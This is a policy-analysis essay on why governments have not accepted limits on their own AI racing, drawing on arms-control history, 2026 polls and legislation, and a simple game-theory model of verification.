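By early December 2026, no state appeared to have publicly cited the seven principles or changed its conduct because of them. Less than six months had passed since publication, a short time for a foreign ministry. It was also a bad year for nuclear diplomacy. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February, and that a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty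 ended without an agreed document. Perry World House nonetheless suggested that cooperation might be easier on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field.

If a state does act, it will be hard to tell whether the text influenced it. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government that follows principle 2 may only be continuing an existing policy.

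The organisers regard the principles as a beginning. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, described an "Asilomar Process" to turn the principles into practical safeguards. They also called for a standing forum in which AI developers and outside security experts would decide which new capabilities need scrutiny or limits. They reasoned that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond. Bartosch and colleagues had instead wanted public authorities to set the limits and companies to have no decisive say. The organisers do want governments involved. According to the summary of the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), they call on governments, AI firms and security experts to shape the technology jointly, but this is still some way from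 getting governments to sign anything.

### What this explanation predicts

In its strict form, the explanation predicts that appeals with no state parties will not change how states behave, whatever the subject and however eminent the signatories. This is consistent with governments endorsing such appeals, as California's legislature did with the 2017 principles, which it had not helped to write, but not with governments adopting them. Pugwash, a Cold War scientists' movement, also had no state members, so the strict form is wrong if Pugwash's work led governments to restrain their own weapons programmes.

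A looser form of this explanation predicts only that, among texts calling for similar sacrifices from governments, those that officials helped to write will have higher uptake than those they merely received. But governments are more likely to send officials to help draft a text when they already favour the outcome, so higher uptake could reflect what they wanted all along. Cases in which officials joined the drafting while their governments were still reluctant are better evidence. Participation probably mattered if those governments later accepted limits on themselves, and probably didn't if they ignored the text.

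## Explanation two: the subject was not yet a political issue

A head of government has time for only a few subjects. A subject usually gets their attention because voters care about it, something has gone badly wrong, or a rival government has made a move that needs a response. Cross counted this kind of attention, or political salience, among the conditions for expert influence.

Between 2015 and 2018, the case for avoiding an AI race had little political support. Advanced AI had caused no disaster. No bloc of voters was demanding slower development, partly because the benefits would be spread across everyone instead of going to a particular group. A minister who took up the issue would have spent time and goodwill on a danger that might be decades away. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a law professor who signed the Asilomar principles, told the Future of Life Institute that people plan badly for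 the long term "because our civil systems don't encourage it".

Rival governments did push AI onto leaders' agendas, but as a contest to win. By December 2020, more than 30 countries and regions had published national AI strategies, starting with Canada in 2017, according to Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*. Since leaders were clearly interested in AI, this explanation can only claim that they paid little attention to the danger of racing.

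This explanation is easier to test than the first, because public attention to AI later rose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months AI was a subject of everyday conversation. If low public attention had been holding governments back, they should have done more to avoid a race after that.

### How much attention AI received from 2015 to 2018

Bloomberg Government, a data service, found that 149 bills, committee reports and research reports in the US Congress of 2017–2018 used at least one AI keyword. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) described this as a more than tenfold increase over earlier years, so Congress had paid very little attention to AI when the Puerto Rico letter came out.

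The total for 2019–2020 was 486, made up of 173 pieces of legislation, 70 committee reports and 243 reports from the Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for members. Research staff therefore produced half of the total. Members introduce well over 10,000 bills and resolutions in a typical two-year Congress, so fewer than 2% mentioned AI even then.

Speakers in the British parliament rarely mentioned AI before 2016. Mentions peaked in 2018, the year of the Lords committee's report, then fell in 2019 and rose again in 2020. Britain's raw numbers are higher than America's, but the AI Index (2018) warned against comparing them. If ten members mention AI in one debate, the American method counts one event and the British method counts up to ten comments.

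All these counts overstate interest in racing. A bill on hospital software that mentions AI once counts as much as a bill devoted to AI, and competition between developers does not have its own category.

Press coverage gives a better idea of which worries were common. The GDELT Project, which monitors online news in 65 languages, searched AI articles from roughly the two and a half years to mid-2019 for words about three concerns. Words about jobs appeared in 17.7% of the articles, words about bias in 2.4%, and "killer robots" or "autonomous weapons" in 0.99%. The project did not measure racing between developers as a theme. The share of AI coverage that was positive rose from 12% in January 2016 to 30% that July, and stayed near 30% for the next two years.

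*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. In the survey, 82% thought AI and robots should be carefully managed, while 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. But agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort, and politicians pay more attention to what people complain about without prompting and what changes their votes. There is little sign that AI prompted such complaints or changed votes in 2018.

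Low public attention can't be the whole explanation, though. Autonomous weapons appeared in about 1% of AI coverage, yet governments had been discussing them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Governments held no comparable talks about a race between AI developers. Diplomats can evidently take up a subject before voters notice it, at least when a suitable forum already exists and the subject is reasonably well defined.

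### Disagreement among the researchers

Politicians who asked the experts what to worry about would have received conflicting advice. Dan Weld, the signatory bothered by principle 19, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he had been "a little bit torn" about signing the Asilomar principles. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists misusing AI than about a system deciding by itself to kill people. He didn't think people should spend much time worrying about existential risk.

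Weld argued that the immediate danger depends less on how intelligent a system is than on what it can do without supervision. He compared AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, with the much less intelligent trading software of the firm Knight Capital. AlphaGo could not hurt anyone, while the trading software lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Weld still thought some people should study the problems of human-level AI, and he supported funding for that research.

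Other signatories had different worries. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, was alarmed about an arms race, but he described one in weapons running on "stupid AI" that armed forces were already testing. According to Weld's interviewer, Yoshua Bengio was concerned about misuse and thought much of the conference had been about design going wrong.

None of them argued against race avoidance. Weld's reasoning even supports it, since a firm that rushes out badly tested trading software to beat a competitor is doing what principle 5 warns against. But asking a government rather than a firm to hold back requires a danger large enough to outweigh national advantage, and researchers disagreed about whether AI posed one. An official who listened to Weld could reasonably have put unemployment first, because it was more immediate, voters understood it, and a government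 could prepare for it without its rivals' consent.

### The pause letter and the Bletchley summit, 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, whose signatories included Musk and several senior AI scientists. It asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly, which the Asilomar principles had not done. No government imposed a moratorium, and no leading laboratory announced a pause.

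Seven months later the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. This is good evidence for the salience explanation because it gives a comparison within one country. In 2018 ministers did not pursue the Lords committee's proposal for an international summit. In 2023 a government led by the same party organised one, although relations between Washington and Beijing had worsened and a summit with both was presumably harder to arrange. The prime minister had changed too, but the main difference was that almost everyone had now heard of AI.

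The summit's main product was the Bletchley Declaration, in which the United States, China, the European Union and more than two dozen other countries recognised that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" and that international cooperation was the best way to deal with its risks. The Washington Post's *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks* (2023) described the declaration as a statement of mission and purpose, with no specifics on how the cooperation would work. The signatories endorsed an aim close to race avoidance, but none committed to giving anything up for it.

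Other results were more concrete. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credited the summit with a joint commitment by governments and leading companies to test advanced models before release. Cuéllar was not a detached observer, since he was president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that had helped with the preparations. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and governments backed a scientific report on AI risks led by Bengio. These measures would help officials find out what companies' models could do, but they did not oblige any government to delay a system of its own.

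The older disagreement about priorities also appeared at Bletchley. US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London that day about harms AI was already causing, such as wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition. Tegmark, by contrast, reported a "surprising consensus" at the summit that governments could deal with present and existential threats together.

President Biden also acted at home, issuing an executive order two days before the summit that required certain companies to tell the government about the training and testing of models that could threaten national security. This requirement was binding, but it applied to companies rather than the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

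### Opinion and policy in 2026

By 2026 AI was a political issue in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought development was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

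In the November midterm elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Enough of these restrictions would slow American AI, but the votes are weak evidence that the public wanted to end the race with China, because a person can vote against a data centre over noise or electricity bills without having any opinion about the race.

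Pressure also came from inside the industry. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This request is much more usable than principle 5 because it is addressed to a specific government, and an official could tell whether that government had granted it.

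In September Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Altman said that OpenAI was slowing its development too. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," Altman wrote, in a post quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At least in public, two "teams" were accepting the norm that principle 5 had addressed to them nine years earlier. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, so there were worries about how long the restraint could last.

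The US government put some controls on AI companies. In a June executive order, Trump called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) interpreted these measures as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

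The government made one of its own leading companies withdraw its best models for almost three weeks, so it was clearly willing to give up some commercial speed. But these controls apply to release, and a company can keep developing a model that it may not yet sell. Early access also gives the government new models before anyone else. The framework's stated purpose does not require officials to slow their own use of AI, or to let a rival country get ahead for the sake of safety.

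### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most demanding proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would permanently ban both.

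It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing such systems and get approval before releasing them to the public. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban also covers systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions.

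The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. The bill is an unusually clear test of race avoidance because, by passing it, Congress would accept the risk that another country would not pause.

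It is less clear whether the ban would restrain the government. The summary applies it to any "person or entity", and American courts do not usually read "person" to include the federal government unless Congress makes that plain. If the final text covered the armed forces and intelligence agencies, the ban would reach the fourth step of uptake, because it would legally bind the United States until Congress repealed it. If the text covered only companies, the ban would be a strict industrial regulation.

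Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reported on 2 December that the Senate Commerce Committee had not moved Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence since receiving it in September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January. A majority would help him get hearings and possibly a vote, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

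| Letter or measure | Whom it asks or requires to hold back | Governments' uptake of race avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories, with a government moratorium if they refuse | No step |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Companies, through reporting duties | No step; revoked in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Nobody | Endorsed a related aim, cooperation on safety |
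| US executive order, June 2026 | Companies, on a voluntary basis | No step |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Developers, through an international effort | No step |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Any "person or entity" | Endorsed by its sponsors; not passed |

### Whether any state has limited its own racing

The most likely place to find such a limit is the talks between the United States and China. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. However, Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs. Before their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

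An alert channel can stop an accident from turning into a crisis, and shared testing methods may make both countries' systems safer. Both are compatible with developing AI as fast as possible. Trump evidently wanted cooperation to remain compatible with that pace. In September he had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

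Trump and Xi came closer to a limit in Shenzhen. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If both armed forces follow this, it will restrict states' own use of AI, which the Bletchley Declaration did not do. But it will not restrict development, so either country could keep a person in every military decision and still cut every available corner to build a more capable model first.

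President Trump, who has more influence over the race than any other president, told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead and would stay there. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China appeared to have accepted any limit on its own racing. Other states seem not to have accepted one either, though few of them have a leading laboratory.

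### Whether salience works with a delay

Higher salience led to a summit, safety institutes, controls on companies and a bill that would have been hard to imagine in 2017, but it did not bring any government to the third step on race avoidance. A defender of the explanation can reply that four years is too short. Public alarm about nuclear fallout spread after an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and the treaty banning most nuclear tests came only in 1963. Voters need time to replace politicians, who then need time to write laws and negotiate with other countries. The American voters who were worried about AI in September 2026 have since elected a new Congress, but it has not yet met.

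This reply is reasonable, and the evidence so far is not enough to reject the explanation. But it assumes that attention pushes governments toward restraint. The same events that frightened the public also persuaded leaders that the AI race was worth winning. In September 2026, Trump discussed AI at the UN and with Xi within a single week, and he concluded that his country should stay ahead. A lack of attention can explain why a government in 2017 never considered race avoidance, but not why a government would reject it after considering it.

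This explanation also needs a limit on the delay, or no amount of inaction could count against it. If AI followed the timetable of the test ban, the nine years from ChatGPT's release would end in late 2031. Signs of movement should appear well before then. For example, Congress might extend the Sanders bill explicitly to federal agencies, or the talks with China might progress from incident alerts to the "basic inspections" that Representative Ro Khanna called for in September. If the public stays as worried as it is now and neither government has accepted even a modest limit on its own development by then, something other than a lack of attention must be the cause.

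## Explanation three: nobody could check or enforce compliance

A government that takes the danger of an AI race seriously may still refuse to slow down, because it cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down and can do little to them if they are not. On this explanation, the race-avoidance norms lacked an agreed safety standard, a way to inspect a rival's programme, and a penalty for violations. Each gap would be serious even without the other two, because inspectors need to know what to look for and a penalty doesn't deter a government that expects to cheat undetected.

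### What principle 5 leaves out

In principle 5, the Asilomar drafters asked teams to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", but in 2017 developers had no agreed safety standard for advanced AI. In her article on the principle that August, Conn was still asking readers how to get teams around the world to develop standards together. John Havens of the IEEE told her that he wanted to "re-invent" what safety meant, so that it covered people's values and personal data as well as physical harm. Without a common standard, nobody can say whether a laboratory that tests a model for two weeks has cut a corner.

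The principle's only phrase about dealings between teams is "actively cooperate", which doesn't specify whether they should share test results, code, or nothing at all. Conn acknowledged that teams would need outsiders' feedback to notice risks they had missed, but that companies would not want to give away trade secrets. The drafters did include an outside check in principle 8 of the Future of Life Institute list, on AI in the courts, where they asked for explanations "auditable by a competent human authority".

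As for a penalty, the principle has none, so a team that broke it risked nothing but its reputation.

### How likely detection has to be

A simple model shows how much checking an agreement needs. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Two rival states decide each year whether to keep to a common safety standard or to race. If both keep to it, each gets 3 points. If one secretly races while the other keeps to it, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. In any single year, a state gets more points by racing, whatever its rival does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

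Holding back can still benefit a state if the two states will face each other again. Let d be the weight a state puts on the next year, so that d = 0.9 means a payoff next year counts 90% as much as the same payoff now. Let q be the chance each year that the other side detects cheating, after which both states race permanently.

A state that cheats gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately. If its rival finds out, it loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later year. Those losses are worth 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on, which adds up to 2d/(1 − d). Since the state suffers them only with probability q, it does at least as well by holding back when

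q × d(3 − 1)/(1 − d) ≥ 5 − 3

which rearranges to

q ≥ (1 − d)(5 − 3) / (d(3 − 1)).

With these payoffs the two differences cancel, leaving q ≥ (1 − d)/d. The threshold is the same for a state that plans to cheat every year until its rival notices, because it faces the same choice each year.

| Weight on the next year (d) | Future loss if caught | Chance of detection needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 0.11 |
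| 0.8 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 |

Patient rivals can therefore deter cheating even with poor monitoring. At d = 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of detection each year is enough. At d = 0.6, the chance must be at least two in three, and below 0.5 even certain detection does not deter cheating.

A winner-takes-all race lowers d, because the threat of future racing no longer deters cheating once one side has won. Suppose a state values next year at 95% of this year, and each year there is a 5% chance that somebody wins for good. Then d is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9. If that chance is 37%, d falls to about 0.6. A bigger prize also makes cheating more tempting. Raising the cheat's payoff from 5 to 7 doubles the detection needed at any value of d. So a president who, like Trump, sees the race as a contest with one winner needs much better monitoring before an agreement makes sense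 to him.

If there is also a chance f each year that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, the required detection probability q rises by 2f. Half of the increase arises because an honest state now risks punishment too, so cheating adds less to that risk. The other half arises because the agreement is less likely to last, so a cheat has less to lose. At d = 0.9, a 5% rate of false alarms raises the required q from 0.11 to 0.21.

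Restraint has collapsed over a mistake before. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre describe how Britain and Germany both avoided bombing cities early in the Second World War, until German bombers hit central London by accident in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the Blitz followed. Lamberth and Scharre worried that something similar could happen with AI. If monitoring devices reported every change to military software, a routine update on the eve of a conflict could look like cheating.

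### When accidents make cheating unattractive

The model's result changes if cutting corners is dangerous for the state that does it. Suppose accidents reduce the payoff from cheating on a restrained rival from 5 to 2. Holding back yields 3, so a state that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat, even if cheating would go undetected.

It still doesn't want to hold back alone. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 3p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is more than one half. The two states now need only reassurance, which a joint declaration or an exchange of test results might provide.

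Principle 5 fits this case much better than it fits the prisoner's dilemma, because it asked for cooperation without any means of punishing those who refused. The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn in 2017 that racing at the expense of safety makes sense only if you think the benefits "disproportionately go to you". Whether verification was a real obstacle therefore depends on what governments believed about the risk of accidents, not on the true risk. A government that shared the White House's relaxed view of 2016 would probably have put the payoff from cheating closer to 5 than to 2.

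### The one sanction researchers had

Researchers could not fine or inspect anyone, but they could refuse to work. They tried this twice in the spring of 2018.

In February that year KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre on AI and defence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Toby Walsh began asking KAIST about the centre in early March. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* reports that he had heard it was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. On 4 April he and more than 50 other researchers from 30 countries, including Bengio, Russell and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, announced a boycott. In their letter, printed in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018), they said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research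 until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

The president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance almost at once. Walsh said at first it left some questions unanswered, but the signatories called off the boycott within a week.

Unlike principle 5, the boycott letter had a named target, a fairly definite standard and a penalty. But it lacked verification. The researchers had asked for the university's word, and Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* reported that they accepted it. Shin also denied that KAIST had ever intended to build such weapons, so it is hard to know whether the boycott changed the centre's plans or only led him to describe them in public.

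The computer scientist Ronald Arkin thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory, according to Crowder (2018) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Crowder conceded that Arkin might have a point, but suspected that only extreme action could slow the development of such weapons. The boycott's breadth probably also explains its speed, since a university suffers if foreign colleagues stop visiting. An arms company or defence ministry suffers much less, and the researchers did not threaten to boycott either.

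The Google employees' protest against Project Maven was larger. Google had signed the 18-month contract to analyse drone footage in September 2017. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) noted that Google had not promised to turn down other military AI work. But the company published AI principles that month, and in October it dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract, as Belfield recorded.

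Those principles included commitments not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The commitments lasted less than seven years. Google removed them in February 2025, weeks after Trump's inauguration, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In April 2026 the company announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, stopped work the next day, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle interviewed her for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

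Meanwhile, the Pentagon continued Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built a new system for it under a $480 million contract signed in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026, the deputy defence secretary ordered that the system become a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), published during a campaign of thousands of strikes on Iran, reported that the system was already the American military's main AI system by then.

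Belfield anticipated part of this. Google depends on the public using its products, so bad publicity hurts it, while Palantir relies on a few large clients and is less vulnerable. He also expected universities to produce many more AI specialists, which would make each one easier to replace unless demand grew as fast. Governments can also penalize companies. By March 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over the safety guardrails on its Claude model, which Palantir's system used.

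Refusing to work is also a weak way to prevent a race between states, because it slows down only the countries whose researchers refuse. The KAIST signatories included one professor from mainland China and none from Russia.

### What studies of arms control say about verification

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to restrict weapons from ancient India to the present. It concludes that an agreement is more feasible when its terms are clear, states are able to comply, each can see whether the others are complying, and few states need to agree. Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have made almost no difference. States used poison gas in the First World War despite binding treaties, while an informal group of countries has limited exports of the ingredients for chemical weapons since 1985. So the Asilomar principles' status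 as soft law doesn't by itself explain why they didn't restrain anyone.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that states keep agreements mainly because they fear that their rivals will respond to a breach in kind. This threat, the same one as in the model above, works only if rivals can see the breach. With AI they often can't, because a "smart" missile may look exactly like a "dumb" one. The table lists the four methods of checking that Scharre and Lamberth considered. The last column applies each to principle 5, which they did not discuss.

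| Method | Main weaknesses | What it would show about corner-cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect software and facilities | Exposes military secrets; a state can change the software after the inspectors leave | A good deal, if inspectors also saw safety test records |
| Restrict visible features, such as the size of armed drones | Also rules out systems that nobody is worried about | Nothing |
| Set rules for visible behaviour, such as how unmanned ships approach other vessels | An update can change the behaviour; some uses are invisible | Little until a system is in use |
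| Control chips and large computing facilities | Better algorithms need fewer chips; trained models are easy to copy | How much a rival is training, but not how carefully |

Chips are the most promising of these for advanced AI. Lamberth and Scharre noted that developers train leading models on thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and that only a few countries control the equipment for making them. But a limit based on chips goes out of date. On one standard test of image recognition, the computing power needed for a given result halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, the requirement falls to one-sixteenth in three years, so officials would have to keep lowering the limit to catch the same capability.

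A more basic problem is that counting chips measures how much computing power a laboratory has, and principle 5 is about how careful it is. Two laboratories with identical computing facilities could run very different safety tests, and satellite images would not show the difference. Governments could agree to cap computing power instead, which would be easier to check. But that would mean asking developers to slow down, and the Asilomar principles contain no such request.

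Inspectors could look at safety tests directly, but the more a state reveals to prove that it is complying, the more a rival learns about its weaknesses. In the model, suppose that inspections reduce each side's return by 0.5 a year for as long as the agreement lasts. Holding back then yields 2.5 and cheating 4.5, and the chance of detection needed at d = 0.9 rises from 0.11 to 0.15. Inspections would be worth having if they raised the chance of detection by more than that, but a military that guards its software closely may consider the loss far greater than 0.5.

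*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports. It concludes that verification is essential, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, failed to expose a vast Soviet programme. Five cases are not many, and the details suggest that inspection was rarely enough by itself. An Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, inspectors reported that Iran was still complying, but the deal unravelled anyway. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START in August 2022 and later cited Western support for Ukraine as a reason.

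The penalties were weaker still. The international inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons can report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, but they can't impose sanctions or use force. Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining the treaty against them in 2013. The chemical weapons body didn't suspend any of Syria's rights until 2021, and Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria. A similar body for AI would have the same difficulty with the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, because both have vetoes.

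The technical problem of checking compliance was still unsolved in 2026. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrasted AI with the missiles covered by a 1987 treaty, which banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, knew of no equivalent measurement that would reveal a dangerous AI system before it did harm. Research on interpreting neural networks had not produced evidence that all experts would accept. The two researchers thought it might be too early for formal limits and suggested confidence-building measures, such as more openness about military AI research, as a possible first step.

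Fujimoto and Benz also cited a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for a penalty that needs no court. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states would sabotage any rival that tried to seize sole dominance in AI. But they would have to detect the attempt before it succeeded, so verification would still be necessary. A false alarm would also do more damage than in the model, because states would sabotage a rival that had done nothing wrong.

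### The European Union's power over companies

The European Union has closed much of the gap for companies by putting rules for general-purpose AI models in a statute. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate the models to check compliance, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

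This is much closer to an enforceable version of principle 5 than anything that existed in 2018, though a provider that meets the requirements can still develop models as fast as it likes. It also shows that AI can be regulated even though it is software. The Commission can use these powers because companies that want European customers must accept European law. No authority has comparable power over states, so the Commission could not fine an American or Chinese defence ministry for skipping safety tests.

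### Treaties that states could not verify

States sometimes sign treaties without a formal way to check compliance, which counts against this explanation. Scharre and Lamberth listed several, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, the 1925 protocol against poison gas, and a 2002 agreement between the United States and Russia to reduce their nuclear forces. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspections either, perhaps because states expected to notice one another's battleships under construction.

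In most of these cases a breach was visible anyway. Army doctors can recognise wounds from gas or expanding bullets, and satellites can photograph missile silos. Several powers also protected themselves by declaring that the gas protocol would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. But a laboratory that skips a safety test leaves no such evidence, at least until something goes wrong. This explanation therefore still accounts for why a promise not to race would be hard to keep.

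It explains less convincingly why no government made the promise. A pledge that nobody can check is easy to sign, so a government that planned to cheat should have been happy to sign one.

Some governments may find it harder to cheat than others. Journalists revealed Google's role in Project Maven about six months after the company signed the contract. A similar project in China might have stayed secret much longer. Suppose that, in the model, the yearly chance of detection is 0.5 for the United States and 0.05 for China, and d is 0.9. The agreement would then restrain the United States but not China, and American officials would have good reason to refuse it. Lamberth and Scharre added that democracies are somewhat more likely than other states to keep to a treaty after an opponent has broken it, which would make an uneven agreement worse for democracies.

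If this explanation is right, better monitoring should make governments more willing to accept limits, even when the technology is as valuable to them as before. We should also expect governments that want an agreement to fund ways to check it, as they did with research on detecting underground nuclear explosions during the test-ban talks. There is little sign that any government funded comparable work on AI development between 2015 and 2018. Officials may not yet have considered how to check an agreement, but a government that preferred to race would have had no reason to fund such work.

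## Explanation four: governments saw more to gain from racing

The fourth explanation is that governments understood the request to avoid racing and preferred to compete. The first three assume that a government might have held back if the texts, the politics or the monitoring had been better.

This explanation draws on realism, a school of thought in international relations. Realists start from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them from one another. A government can't be sure what its rivals intend, and their intentions may change with the next leader, so it judges them by what they are able to do. A rival's progress is therefore a possible threat even when relations are good, and giving up an advantage in return for a promise is risky.

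States can end up racing even if none of them wants a war. In what realists call a security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, its rival can't tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, and the rival arms too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expected superintelligence to make the dilemma intense, because some writers think the first state to build it could dominate the rest. They added that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead. Armed forces think this way about ordinary technology too, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) wrote that they naturally want to lead their rivals or, failing that, to keep up with them.

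Realists expect a norm to survive where the strongest states lose little by it, or where their rivals lose more. Lamberth and Scharre likewise thought that a state's wish to limit a weapon depends on how it weighs the weapon's military value against its horribleness, such as cruelty to soldiers or a destabilising effect on world politics. The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons fits this view well, since neither president had an obvious use for a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites the agreement as an example of the two countries' shared interest in avoiding inadvertent war.

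States may also support limits that mainly hurt other states. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as one of three aims of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, so it was willing to slow another country's AI development.

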